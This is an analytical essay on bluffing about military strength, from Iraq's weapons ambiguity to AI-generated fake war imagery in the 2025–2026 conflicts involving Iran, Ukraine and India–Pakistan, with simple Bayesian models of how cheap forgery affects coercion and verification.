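Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s and was working on a nuclear bomb when an American-led coalition drove its army out of Kuwait in 1991. The ceasefire required it to give up these weapons and let United Nations inspectors confirm it, and economic sanctions would continue until then. Iraq declared some weapons and hid others. That summer it secretly destroyed much of what it had hidden, with no inspectors present and few reliable records, removing the best evidence that it had disarmed.

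The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, claiming that the country still had weapons of mass destruction and ties to terrorists. Helfont (2023) recounts in *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood* that it quickly became clear after the invasion that Iraq had no such weapons. Historians then had to explain why Saddam Hussein, the Iraqi president, had not proved that the weapons did not exist.

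One explanation is that Saddam deliberately maintained doubt about his weapons. It draws on the 2004 report by Charles Duelfer, the chief American weapons investigator in Iraq, and on the Iraqi Perspectives Project, a US military study of captured documents and interviews with Iraqi officials. Saddam saw Iran as a threat and thought it would be less likely to attack if it believed he still had chemical weapons. After his capture, he told an FBI interviewer that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about the American response to his refusal to readmit inspectors. This is useful evidence, but after his defeat he had an obvious reason to describe his failure as a calculated risk.

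In *Cheater's Dilemma*, Braut-Hegghammer (2020) describes how each Iraqi admission of something hidden confirmed that the government had been lying and made the lifting of sanctions less likely, while continued denial also kept the sanctions in place. Saddam also faced what social scientists call a principal–agent problem, because he could not be sure that subordinates with their own interests would carry out his orders. An official who had helped to hide weapons in 1991 might fear punishment for revealing it, whatever Saddam now wanted. In later work with Iraqi records, Braut-Hegghammer finds that Iraqi officials disagreed among themselves about what to disclose and what to deny.

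Iraqi efforts to comply with the UN's demands could look like concealment. Americans intercepted a radio message in which one Iraqi officer told another to remove the expression "nerve agents" wherever it came up in the wireless instructions. Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, played the recording to the Security Council in February 2003 as evidence of a cover-up. The Iraqi Perspectives researchers later concluded that the officers had been trying to make sure their units complied.

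The two explanations may fit different periods. Deliberate ambiguity is plausible for the 1990s, when the penalty was sanctions and occasional bombing. It is much less plausible for the last months before the war, when Iraq readmitted the inspectors and formally declared that it had no prohibited weapons. By then, a government that had been bluffing deliberately would have wanted the inspectors to discover that it had no such weapons, and Braut-Hegghammer's account better explains why Iraq failed to demonstrate this.

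### Why suspicion brought an invasion

Saddam could not send one message to Tehran and another to Washington. Any doubt about Iraq's weapons that might deter Iran also gave the United States a reason to act, because it worried more about what Iraq might soon have than about what it already had. According to an argument published on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Washington invaded mainly to stop a suspected Iraqi nuclear programme, which it thought would cause a large and rapid shift in the balance of power.

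A suspected nuclear programme can invite an attack that a finished weapon would prevent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that war would do the United States 20 units of harm if Iraq had no nuclear weapon and 150 if it did, and that living with a nuclear-armed Iraq would do 100. If Iraq certainly had a bomb, Washington would leave it alone, because 150 is more than 100. If Iraq had no bomb yet but might have one in a few years, with probability q, the expected harm from waiting would be 100 × q, and war would do less harm than waiting whenever q was above 0.2.

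Chemical weapons were not frightening enough to solve Saddam's problem. American commanders expected the Iraqi army to use them and sent their troops in with protective suits.

To be safe in this example, Iraq had to bring q below 0.2. Suppose that American leaders initially thought a hidden programme 80 per cent likely, and believed that each round of inspections had a 30 per cent chance of finding it if it existed. By Bayes' rule, inspectors would have to find nothing in eight rounds. If American leaders thought that Iraqi skill at hiding things cut the chance to 10 per cent, it would take 27 rounds. Iraq's earlier deceptions had made its later honesty much harder to prove. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. They had been back in Iraq for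 less than four months, and the invasion began on 20 March.

This assumes that American leaders would have changed their minds if they had known the truth. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides historians into two camps. The security school holds that the Bush administration went to war because of Iraq's suspected weapons and links to terrorists. The hegemony school holds that it went to war to preserve and extend American dominance, including by spreading liberal democracy. If the hegemony school is right, the weapons were mostly a public justification, and even a perfect inspection might not have saved Saddam, though it would have made the war harder to justify to allies and Congress.

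### Claims about military AI

In January 2026 the US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, published an AI strategy with the stated aim of making the United States the world's undisputed AI-enabled fighting force. The department promised to remove "bureaucratic barriers", invest in computing infrastructure, turn intelligence "into weapons in hours not years" and give American AI models to its three million civilian and military personnel.

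An article in The Conversation called this "AI peacocking", meaning loud public signalling that hides how unreliable the systems are. The suspicion is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. The article relies on a 2025 study of companies, 95 per cent of which had earned no return on generative AI. A company's failure to profit from a chatbot may have little to do with whether software can identify a tank in a photograph, and the models have improved a great deal since the study. The article also treats the three million people as members of the public, although the department was describing its own workforce. Its stronger point is that commanders who have believed their own publicity may find in a crisis that a brittle system fails.

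The strategy is mostly a statement of intent. The department attached no demand to it, so it is not a bluff in the strict sense, although a rival might still be more cautious after reading it.

Vasily Dandykin, a retired Russian naval captain, told NEWS.ru that the Pentagon's plans to bring AI into its work might be a deception meant to confuse Russia or China. He compared them to SDI, which he described as a fake that made the Soviet Union waste huge sums on countermeasures. His account of SDI is weak, because the United States spent more than $30 billion on the programme and Podvig finds no substantial extra burden on the Soviet economy. The Russian military editor Viktor Murakhovsky accepts only part of that account. In Space Daily's *How USSR Rose Victorious in Reagan's Star Wars Race*, he calls American statements that such systems were close "nothing but a bluff", but insists that Soviet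 work on space weapons had started earlier. Dandykin's remark is more useful as evidence of a Russian attitude than as history. An officer who remembers SDI as a hoax may dismiss a real American advance in AI, just as some Americans refused to believe that the fourth interceptor had hit its target.

### Why AI strength is hard to verify

Trained AI models are harder to count than aircraft because they are files. A model's owner can copy it in hours, store it on ordinary drives and run it in a building that looks like any other data centre. A country that has never trained a powerful model may have stolen one. Two drones can look identical in a photograph even if one finds its own targets and the other has a remote pilot.

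Most published measurements of AI models come from the companies that build them. These companies decide which version to test, how many attempts to allow and which results to announce. Even an honest measurement depends heavily on the set-up. For example, a laboratory could give one model the same puzzles twice and change only the harness, the software that passes the model information and manages what it keeps in view. The model might solve 60 per cent of the puzzles with a plain harness that works for any company's models, and nearly all of them with one that its own developer designed to help it keep track of long tasks.

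Both scores would be genuine, but a government could announce only the higher one to impress a rival or only the lower one to look harmless. The brightened target of 1984 raised the same difficulty, since a real hit in an easier test is weaker evidence of performance in a real attack than it appears on film.

### What inspectors could check

Inspectors have a better chance with the physical equipment that AI needs. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement in which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a certain size. Data centres and their power supplies are visible, and once inspectors have identified them, an agreement could require their operators to hand over usage records. Chips might eventually certify cryptographically how they were used without revealing the details. A joint body would compare these records with chip inventories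 and ask for access when they did not match.

| What inspectors check | What it can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventories | Roughly how much computing a state controls | Smuggled chips, and computing rented abroad |
| Data centres and power use | Where the machines are and how busy they are | What they are working on |
| Usage logs | The size and date of large training runs | How good the resulting model is |
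| Supervised tests | That a system can do at least as well as it did in the test | What the developer held back, and how it would perform in war |

Daley is mainly concerned with giving each side warning of the other's progress, but the same checks would help to expose exaggeration. A state that claims thousands of AI-controlled weapons needs chips to run them. If it also claims to have trained the models itself, it needs large data centres, which use a lot of electricity. Like Proctor and Inlow's estimate of the workers that a large Soviet missile force would need, these checks limit what a state can plausibly claim without showing that the claim is true, since a state could pass them all and still have software that fails in fog.

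A supervised test could come closer to settling the matter if the inspectors chose the tasks, brought the targets and agreed the harness beforehand. The Homing Overlay case shows why they would need control of the targets. But strong states have good reason to refuse, because a test that convinced a rival would also teach it how the system worked and where it failed. A refusal therefore reveals little. If a rival thinks a state is equally likely to be strong or weak, and expects all weak states and nine in ten strong ones to refuse, a refusal lowers its belief that the state is strong only from 50 to 47 per cent.

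Tests are even less help to a state trying to prove that it is not hiding something. A good performance shows that a system has an ability, but a poor one may mean only that the developer held the system back. A government suspected of secretly building a dangerous AI system would be in much the same position as Iraq in 2002, with the added problem that the suspected weapon could fit on a hard drive.

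Daley warns that better monitoring can also make agreement harder, because any access that reassures one side may expose secrets that the other needs in a war. If a small lead in AI could become permanent, the leader would have little reason to accept monitoring. He cites as a precedent the early 1963 negotiations for a complete ban on nuclear tests. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides argued about inspections. Khrushchev offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, not figures from seismologists. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

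## AI-generated evidence of military strength in the wars of 2025 and 2026

Generative AI is software, trained on large collections of existing material, that can produce new text, pictures, sound or video from a short instruction. Synthetic imagery means pictures or video that generative AI has made or altered, including false satellite images.

In the wars of 2025 and 2026, AI-generated imagery appeared alongside older kinds of false evidence of military strength, such as misdated photographs and staged flag-raisings. Millions of people saw the AI-generated imagery, and some journalists published it as real. Investigations published so far have not identified any government that gave up territory, withdrew forces or dropped a demand because of it.

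### Fake attacks in the war with Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which fired back at Israel and at American bases in the Gulf states. According to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*, the New York Times counted more than 110 different AI-generated pictures and videos about the conflict in the war's first two weeks. They showed explosions in Tel Aviv, damage to streets that had not been attacked, and protests by fictional soldiers. Marc Owen Jones, a media researcher at Northwestern University, thought the aim was to exaggerate Iran's military strength and the damage to America's allies.

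Most of the fakes favoured Iran, according to Cyabra. J-Wire's *Iran War and AI fuel fake images* (2026) identifies Cyabra as an Israeli company that detects disinformation. Cyabra's *How Iran Used AI to Fight a War Online* describes a coordinated campaign that drew over 145 million views in less than two weeks, 72 per cent of them on TikTok. Some videos showed Iranian missiles hitting American carriers, Saudi refineries and the Burj Khalifa in Dubai. Others showed Iranian stealth bombers that looked like the American B-2. A second wave in March showed American failure instead, with flag-draped coffins and weeping children.

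These figures measure how far the material spread, not how many people believed it. Cyabra also has a commercial interest in the problem, and its account covers only the pro-Iranian side. Myers, Odenheimer and Solomon found that both sides spread fabricated images in the shorter war of June 2025. Several news organisations, including the reporters' own newspaper, the New York Times, at first reported a manipulated video of Evin prison in Tehran as real.

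It is also unclear how much of the campaign the Iranian government ran. Cyabra points to signs of central direction, such as 1,053 posts at the same hour on 5 March and another 1,191 four hours later. But it classed only 19 per cent of the accounts as inauthentic, so about four in five may have belonged to real people. Some of these people had a financial motive for posting fakes, unrelated to Iran, because X and other platforms pay users according to how many people see their posts, as Brookings points out.

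### How investigators caught the fakes

Most of the exposures came from open-source investigation, in which investigators check military claims against public material such as commercial satellite images and video they can match to a place. The Straits Times' *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* covers two false satellite pictures. Tuquero checked two clips of a burning aircraft carrier in *Videos do not show missile strike on USS Abraham Lincoln* (2026) and looked at pictures of supposed prisoners in *Social media feeds are awash with Iran war misinformation* (2026).

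| What the forgery showed | What gave it away |
|---|---|
| An American radar in Qatar, "completely destroyed" (*Tehran Times*) | Cars parked exactly as in a 2025 Google Earth picture of a base in Bahrain |
| The outline of an aircraft painted on the ground in Iran, which American and Israeli jets had supposedly bombed | Meaningless coordinates, and an invisible watermark from Google's AI tools |
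| The carrier USS *Abraham Lincoln* on fire, first clip | Lines on the deck that did not match photographs of the ship |
| The same ship on fire, second clip | The clip had been online since June 2025 and may come from a video game |
| American soldiers in Iranian captivity | The logo of Gemini, Google's AI model, in the corner |

The *Tehran Times*, a state-aligned English-language newspaper, published a picture labelled as showing damage in Qatar. Someone had made it by adding the damage to a picture of Bahrain taken months earlier. The parked cars were in identical positions in both pictures, which would not happen if they had been taken months apart. The false picture still got millions of views in several languages.

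A detected watermark is conclusive, but its absence proves little, because Google's detector recognises only images marked by Google's own tools. People have to notice the other signs themselves. Tal Hagin, an Israeli analyst who collects such fakes, said that even experienced experts find them increasingly hard to spot. He also described social media accounts that impersonate open-source investigators and present AI-made satellite pictures as intelligence. Like the double agents of 1944, these accounts spread a false story through a channel that the audience already trusts.

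### The burning aircraft carrier

The most widely believed fake in the war concerned the aircraft carrier *Abraham Lincoln*, which was supporting the American attacks from the Arabian Sea. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have hit it with ballistic missiles, and a post on X saying the missiles had sunk the ship had 8 million views by midday on 2 March. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, replied that the missiles "didn't even come close". Iran had apparently fired at the carrier and missed, and the fakes presented the attack as a success.

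Central Command backed its denial with a photograph of the carrier from 28 February and a video from 1 March, according to Lead Stories (2026). The photograph could not rule out a strike the next day, and both images came from the side with the most reason to hide damage. Robert Farley, who teaches national security at the University of Kentucky, made a better argument to Tuquero, which was that sailors on the carrier and the ships around it would have seen a strike and none had reported one. Later events confirmed the denial. Fortune (2026) reported in mid-August that the carrier was still supporting operations against Iran after a record run of more than 240 days at sea without a break.

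Another clip, which users said showed Iran hitting an American carrier, had been circulating since 27 August 2025, six months before the war began, according to NewsMeter's *Fact Check*. Its maker therefore wasn't depicting a particular Iranian attack.

President Trump saw one of the fakes. According to Coast FM's *Trump fooled by fake AI video* (2026), he told reporters that he had asked his generals why the *Abraham Lincoln* looked as if it was on fire. In Yeni Şafak's *Trump claims Iran used AI to fake footage of US carrier* (2026), he quotes a general as answering that "not a bullet was ever fired at it", which was more than Central Command had claimed. The video may have briefly misled a head of government. It had no known effect on his decisions, because he could check on his own ship with one call, whereas the leader of a Gulf state would have had to rely on Washington's account.

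Der Spiegel removed several pictures of Iran that were very likely AI-generated. They came from an agency called SalamPix through a French agency, Abaca Press, and photographs from the same supply had also reached Zeit, Stern, the Süddeutsche Zeitung and the broadcaster WDR. An Iranian photographer admitted passing on images from a Revolutionary Guards platform without labelling them. The German editors normally trusted their supplier and had no reason to check each picture against a satellite image.

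Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, said on 19 March that Iran made the fakes to lie to its own people, according to PolitiFact. That motive would fit a government trying to protect morale under bombardment, and such a campaign can succeed without deceiving any enemy. But it does not explain the large amount of material in Spanish that Cyabra found. The fakes also do not seem to have been attached to any particular demand, so they resemble Khrushchev's bomber display of 1955 more than his Berlin ultimatum.

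The only deception in this war clearly aimed at a government's military analysts may not have needed AI. וולמן's *לא רק טילים ומטוסים* (2026), published on the Hebrew news site ynet, relays a claim by Wired magazine that in the weeks before the attack, while Trump was talking publicly of progress in negotiations, Israeli and American bases put out inflatable aircraft and camouflage nets and sent armoured vehicles towards secondary destinations. This was meant to convince Iranian analysts studying satellite pictures that they were seeing routine training or defensive preparations. If the account is accurate, the United States and Israel were hiding strength, as China did in Korea in 1950. It is not publicly known how far Iranian analysts were deceived.

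The same article describes a second Iranian use of AI, in which forgers edited real satellite pictures to remove bomb damage from Iranian air bases and from oil refineries near Abadan. An air base that looks undamaged suggests that its aircraft can still fly, so removing craters exaggerates Iran's strength as much as inventing a destroyed radar does.

### When satellite pictures stopped

In 1961 the US government owned the satellites that ended the argument over Soviet missiles. By 2026 journalists and researchers could buy satellite images, mostly from private companies. In the first week of the war they used these images to show a burnt-out American operations centre in Kuwait before the Pentagon had given details of the strike. They also used satellite images to show that the United States had probably bombed a school in Minab, in southern Iran, a finding the Pentagon at first disputed.

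Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026) traces how the supply of commercial satellite images ran out. On 6 March Planet Labs, a Californian company whose satellites can photograph most of the Earth's land once a day, began delaying the release of new pictures of the Gulf by four days. On 11 March it lengthened the delay to fourteen days and extended it to the whole of Iran. On 4 April it began withholding all pictures taken since 9 March indefinitely, with releases only case by case. *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (Shakil, 2026) reports that the company said the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to do this. Vantor, a competitor, said that nobody had contacted it, but it was already applying its own limits.

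The stated reason was to keep Iran from using the pictures to target American and allied forces. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, accepted that argument for the two-week delay but not for the indefinite one, since old pictures are of little use against moving targets. He suspected that open-source work had embarrassed the government. There is no evidence that Iran used pictures from any American company, and it had its own sources.

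The delays did the most harm in the first one to three days after a strike. According to the investigator Benjamin Strick, accounts are still in dispute then, and the blackout forced outsiders to trust governments when they should have been testing their claims. Some fakes could still be exposed despite the delay. Anyone could find an old picture and check the parked cars against it. But showing that a picture was false did not show what had happened to the radar, which required a new photograph of the base in Qatar.

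Investigators found partial substitutes. Some bought single images from the European company Airbus for a few hundred dollars each, and others used free but less detailed images from the European Space Agency. Bellingcat, which specialises in open-source work, mapped damage with satellite radar.

Iran released satellite images that it said showed more than a hundred successful strikes on sites belonging to the United States and its partners. Washington Post reporters compared them with the latest high-resolution images they had from Planet and with newer, lower-resolution European ones, and found the Iranian images genuine. Using the Iranian images and older Planet ones, the reporters identified damage to 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment, including several radar systems, at fifteen American military sites. This was far more damage than the US government had acknowledged.

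Iran had damaged American radars, and a newspaper close to its government had forged a picture of a destroyed one. Anyone who ignored Iranian satellite pictures because of the forgery would have underestimated the real damage. The Post's reporters avoided that mistake because they could compare the pictures with others, though one of them, Evan Hill, said newer images from Planet would have given them full confidence.

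### True pictures dismissed as fake

Once convincing fakes are common, true evidence becomes easier to dismiss as fake. This is known as the liar's dividend, and the war with Iran produced several examples. After the strike on the school in Minab, which Iranian authorities said killed about 170 people, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small graves. Some accounts belonging to Iran's exiled opposition called it AI-generated. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Rigot and Alimardani, 2026) reports that later checks showed the photograph was authentic. Iranian officials had dismissed evidence against themselves in the same way for years. An account on X also accused the New York Times of printing an AI-generated picture of a huge crowd in Tehran, but a photojournalist had taken it.

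Presidents can also use the liar's dividend. On 15 March Trump cited the forged carrier and also wrote that Iran had shown "kamikaze boats" that did not exist. According to The Jerusalem Post, Reuters had verified pictures, filmed from the Iraqi port of Basra, in which Iranian boats loaded with explosives appeared to attack two fuel tankers. Trump's correct claim about the carrier made his apparently false claim about the boats more plausible to anyone who had not checked, so doubt about AI made Iran look weaker than it was.

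AI-generated fakes also affected warnings of attack. Rigot and Alimardani report that in June 2025 many Iranians, used to being lied to by their government, did not believe that American and Israeli strikes were dangerous until they saw the results. They distrusted Israeli evacuation warnings, and false alerts made with AI circulated beside the real ones, so some of the people who most needed warning had no reliable way to tell that the danger was real.

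### Russian videos of captured towns

The Institute for the Study of War (ISW, 2025), a research group in Washington that maps the war in Ukraine, argues that Russia tries to achieve aims beyond its physical strength by influencing its opponents' decisions. One method is to inflate reports of progress. On 30 August 2025 Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the Russian general staff, said that his troops had taken 3,500 square kilometres and 149 settlements since March. ISW put the figures at about 2,346 square kilometres and 130 settlements, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia launches battlefield propaganda to sell an inevitable victory that doesn’t exist* (2025). ISW's figures are also estimates, but Gerasimov's could be right only if ISW had missed a third of the territory Russia took.

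Kupyansk, a railway town in north-eastern Ukraine, was one of the places in dispute. ISW calculated that summer that Russia held 6.3 per cent of it, according to RBC-Ukraine. In November Gerasimov told President Putin that Russian troops had taken the whole town. On 12 December Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, published a video of himself beside the sign at its entrance. He could hardly have filmed it there if Russia had controlled the town and the road into it, though the video did not show who held every street. The claim may have misled Putin himself, since Gerasimov was reporting to him.

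Russian soldiers had been staging evidence of captured territory since at least September 2025. They slipped into places their army did not hold and raised a flag on camera, hoping that mapmakers would locate the video and mark the place as Russian. In October one raised a flag on an island near Kherson, and Euromaidan Press reported that Ukrainian troops responded with footage that investigators could match to the spot. Staging these videos required a soldier to go to the place, but in 2026 some Russian sources began using AI to add the soldier and the flag.

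The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (10 September 2026) counts at least 35 videos between 1 June and 30 August that ISW suspects were altered with AI, with eight in June, 13 in July and 14 in August. Detection software identified at least ten of them with high confidence. An ISW assessment of 11 May, reported by United24 Media, had already described a growing number of AI-made flag-raisings. One of the spring videos showed Ukrainian soldiers surrendering in the village of Piskunivka. According to Kyiv Post's *Russia Floods Info Space With AI War Videos as Gains Stall*, it appeared shortly after ISW estimated that Russia had lost 116 square kilometres in a month, its first loss of ground since 2024. On 27 August Gerasimov announced the capture of what appears to be the same village.

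Working out where war footage was filmed is the usual way to check it, but this does not expose these altered videos, because most of the scenery is genuine and the location is correct. Viewers caught them by looking at the people and the flags. In a video from the village of Bilyi Kolodyaz, the soldier was impossibly tall and then vanished, and in another video the flag melted into a roof. Commercial detectors missed some alterations that a trained observer could see, so ISW thinks the true number of altered videos is higher.

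ISW describes the videos as a grassroots effort by military bloggers and some units, and does not believe that the Russian high command organised them. It has seen videos featuring at least ten regiments and brigades. One blogger credited the 36th Motorised Rifle Brigade with taking seven settlements more than 10 kilometres ahead of the real front. A Ukrainian military observer said that the brigade's own army command had already investigated it for exaggerating its gains. On 30 July a Russian source claimed that a general had dismissed the commander of the 127th Motorised Rifle Regiment and one of his battalion commanders after the Bilyi Kolodyaz video.

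ISW thinks that some units may have used the videos to persuade the military leadership that they had met the Kremlin's deadlines, which would fit the reported dismissals. Technicians at Rechlin did something similar in 1939, when they let Hitler think that unfinished aircraft were nearly ready. The practice could also have harmed Russia, because a commander who believes his forces hold a village will not send troops to take it and may send supplies there.

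### Were the claims meant to win territory?

Russia has demanded in peace talks that Ukraine hand over the part of the Donetsk region that Ukraine still holds, including a chain of fortified towns, one of which is Kostiantynivka. In the opening section's model, inflated reports of Russian progress can lower the threshold at which a target gives way. They make resistance look more harmful to the target, and they make a concession look smaller because a town that seems about to fall is worth less in negotiations.

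There is fairly good evidence that the Kremlin intended this. On 3 July 2026 Putin held a staged meeting at which he greatly exaggerated Russian progress in Kostiantynivka, and at least four suspect videos of flags in the city appeared that day and the next. According to his aide Yuri Ushakov, Putin stressed the city's capture in a call with Trump on 4 July and said that Ukraine's European partners had a false picture of the front. United24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, reported ISW's view that the inflated figures were designed to press Ukraine to accept Russian demands and to persuade Western governments to cut their support. Litnarovych and Frolova's *Russia Uses Border Raids as “Cognitive Warfare” to Shape Peace Talks* reports a similar ISW argument about small cross-border attacks.

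The videos are weaker evidence of that purpose. According to United24 Media, a Ukrainian general said on 15 June that Russian commanders had already reported the capture of Kostiantynivka to their superiors. Putin may therefore have been repeating and exaggerating a false report from his commanders, and the bloggers may simply have been illustrating what he said.

Ushakov's account shows what Putin told Trump, but not what Trump believed. The American government had its own satellites, so it did not depend on Russian videos, and Kyiv could ask its troops in the town. The public in Russia and abroad was easier to mislead, and some Russian commanders probably were too. None of the published accounts links a Ukrainian withdrawal or a change in American policy to one of these videos, and on 31 August Ukraine still held most of the settlements shown in them.

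On 12 August Zelensky announced that Ukrainian troops had retaken 26 settlements in the south-east, and ISW estimated that Ukraine had recovered about 627 square kilometres there and in a neighbouring sector since late January. Two days later a Russian blogger posted footage that supposedly showed Russian soldiers still holding several of the villages, but detection software identified scenes from six of them as AI-altered.

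### Rafale losses in the fighting between India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025. Pakistan, which flies Chinese J-10 fighters, claimed to have shot down six Indian aircraft, including several French-built Rafales. India admitted some losses but rejected that number. Later that year, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the American Congress, said India had reportedly lost only three aircraft, which may not all have been Rafales, according to Arab News' *China ran campaign to discredit French Rafale fighter after India-Pakistan conflict*.

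The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission also accused China of a disinformation campaign to hurt sales of the Rafale. In the original version, quoted by ThePrint, the Commission wrote that fake social media accounts had spread AI and video game images of supposed debris to promote another Chinese fighter, the J-35. Many news reports repeated this, but the Commission has since corrected it. Its *Errata to 2025 Annual Report* (2025) removes the reference to AI, describes the images as mislabelled photographs and video game clips presented as combat footage, and names the J-10 as the aircraft China wanted to sell. A spokeswoman for the Chinese foreign ministry had already dismissed the Commission as biased and without credibility.

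Pakistan apparently did shoot down Indian aircraft with Chinese weapons, so the campaign's false pictures exaggerated a success that an investigator could partly confirm. Germany's displays of the Luftwaffe to foreign visitors also exaggerated something partly real. The intended audience for the pictures included governments that buy fighters.

The Commission first reported that Chinese embassy officials had persuaded Indonesia to halt a purchase of Rafales, then corrected this too, because the attempt had failed. In October 2025, however, Indonesia confirmed that it would buy 42 J-10s. Its defence ministry had said earlier that it would consider reports of the J-10's performance against India, some of which may have come from the disinformation. Indonesia was under no threat, gave up nothing and might have bought the J-10 anyway, so the purchase was not a concession. Of these cases, it is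 still the closest to a government acting on fabricated pictures of military strength, and the Commission no longer claims that AI produced the pictures.

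## Whether AI-made deception could replace the force behind subversion

No government is known to have given way because of the war fakes of 2025 and 2026. Such fakes may be more useful for subversion, because a subverter has to frighten only a few officials, as the CIA did in Guatemala. Whether AI-made fakes could frighten them without an army depends partly on how much subversion needs one.

### What subversion achieves without force

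Subversion has a poor record on its own. In *A new and better quiet option?*, Maschmeyer distinguishes campaigns that manipulate a government's policy, erode a country's strength or overthrow its rulers. He finds that the more a campaign could achieve, the more likely it is to fail. States often tried to manipulate each other's policies during the Cold War, but there is little evidence that they changed any. Operations to replace a government failed more often than they succeeded, and even successful ones often did not reduce the risk of conflict between the two countries.

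Maschmeyer also draws on Blackstock, a Cold War writer on covert operations, who thought that when an operation clearly fails, the sponsor must either give up or intervene with its own troops. When it succeeds, the sponsor may use its influence inside the country to seize power openly, which often takes "the use or threat of military force". Maschmeyer infers that subversion alone cannot give a foreign state full political control. Czechoslovakia in 1968 fits this. Moscow sent an army even though the country's president and commander-in-chief, Ludvík Svoboda, "was our man", according to a later statement by General Mayorov, who commanded the Soviet-led invasion.

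Iran in 1953 shows the limits of the claim. The CIA first tried to turn powerful Iranians against Prime Minister Mohammad Mossadegh. When that failed, it used its agents and allied groups to start a revolt that drove him from office. No foreign army was threatening Tehran, but Iranian soldiers with tanks joined the revolt. A subverter can apparently do without outside force if some of the country's own forces will act. The record also omits operations that nobody discovered.

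The count of successes also depends on what counts as subversion. *A Measure Short of War* (Kastner and Wohlforth, 2025), a history of subversion between great powers, uses the broad phrase "hostile, unwanted action" for what a state does inside a rival's borders. Maschmeyer's narrower definition covers only secret, non-military means. He still lists Guatemala as a case of subversion, although the colonels there gave way largely because they feared an American invasion. If that fear counts as force, Guatemala is not a success for subversion alone.

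In earlier work Maschmeyer disputed the view that information technology makes states much more effective short of war. His argument rests on a "trilemma", which a review in Lawfare, an online national security publication, describes as a trade-off between speed, intensity and control in which a subverter can often have only two. Jason Healey, who studies cyber conflict, objected in Lawfare that American bomber commanders in the Second World War would have recognised the same trade-off, so it cannot be what distinguishes subversion. Maschmeyer replied, also in Lawfare, that subversion works by secretly exploiting a system, whereas a weapon stays lethal even if the victim knows it is coming.

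His reply also applies to fabricated strength. A real armoured division is just as dangerous after a reconnaissance aircraft photographs it, but an invented one becomes useless. A subverter who relies on fabricated backing instead of real backing has two secrets to keep, and the exposure of either could end the campaign.

### What AI changes in each condition

The opening section listed five conditions that make a bluff more likely to succeed, and AI affects them very unevenly.

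A bluff is safer when the target cannot check it. The United States or China would be hard to fool with a forged photograph of bombers on a runway, because their satellites would show that the runway was empty. A colonel in a small country may have no satellite and may know only what he sees on his phone or hears from foreign officials. Commercial satellite pictures had narrowed that gap until American companies began withholding them during the war with Iran.

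AI could make more difference to the channels that carry the story, because earning a target's trust used to take a spy years. Maschmeyer's example is Günter Guillaume, an East German agent who became one of the closest advisers of the West German chancellor Willy Brandt. A spy that close can learn what worries his target and play on his personality. Maschmeyer argues that forged information online has no personal relationship behind it, and he knows of no online operation that compares with Guillaume's. But chatbots can now keep up a plausible correspondence with hundreds of people at once for months. German intelligence trusted Garbo, the British double agent, for years based on letters and radio messages. A chatbot posing as an informant might earn similar trust, at least until someone asked to meet in person.

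Forgers can use AI to fit a story to what each official already fears, in the official's own language and with details from leaked messages. This tailoring probably adds little where the fear is obvious, as it was in 1944. Even with AI, the deceiver may not know whether the officers who matter have seen the story or believed it. Hackers could help by reading officials' messages. Maschmeyer notes that most cyber operations are already espionage.

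A bluff also needs some real strength, which software cannot provide. AI can make twenty drones look like two hundred, but the twenty have to be real. In Guatemala, a few fighter planes swayed officers who had dismissed weeks of broadcasts.

Finally, the bluff has to last until the target gives way. The planners of 1944 spent months preparing their phantom army, but a forger can now make a video in minutes. A deceiver can therefore prepare a bluff during a crisis that is too short for the target to check it carefully. Defenders are somewhat faster too, since they can search old pictures automatically, but they still have to wait for a satellite to pass over.

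### A forged picture before and after forgery becomes cheap

The opening section's model can show how easily made forgeries affect evidence. As before, the target initially believes there is a 0.2 probability that the coercer is strong. It loses 40 by yielding and 100 by resisting a strong coercer, so its threshold for yielding is a probability of 0.4.

Suppose the coercer shows a satellite picture of new missile launchers. At first forgery is difficult, and 90 per cent of strong coercers can show such a picture but only 10 per cent of weak ones. By Bayes' rule the target's belief after seeing it is

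0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.69.

The target yields. Then AI makes forgery easy, and 80 per cent of weak coercers can show the picture. The belief should now be

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.22.

The picture is now nearly worthless as evidence, and a target that knows this resists. A target that has not noticed the change still puts 0.1 into the formula, gets 0.69 and yields. Its only mistake is an outdated belief about how hard the picture is to fake.

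The table follows 100 such crises, 20 of them with strong coercers, and counts only those in which the target sees a picture.

| | Forgery is hard | Forgery is easy, target unaware | Forgery is easy, target aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures shown | 26 | 82 | 82 |
| Pictures with real launchers behind them | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Target's belief after a picture | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Target's response | Yields | Yields | Resists |
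| Target's total loss | 1,040 | 3,280 | 1,800 |

The unaware target gives in to 64 empty threats. Because it never tests them, it would learn of its mistake only by hearing about another government's experience or coming across a forgery by accident.

A 34 per cent suspicion that forgery has become this easy is enough to protect the target, because its belief that the coercer is strong then falls to the threshold of 0.4 after it sees the picture. The benefit of AI forgery therefore goes mainly to whoever first uses it on a target that still trusts the evidence, since later forgers face targets that have heard about it. Once targets often resist, weak coercers also have less reason to try. In the model's equilibrium, about a third of weak coercers show the picture and the target is undecided.

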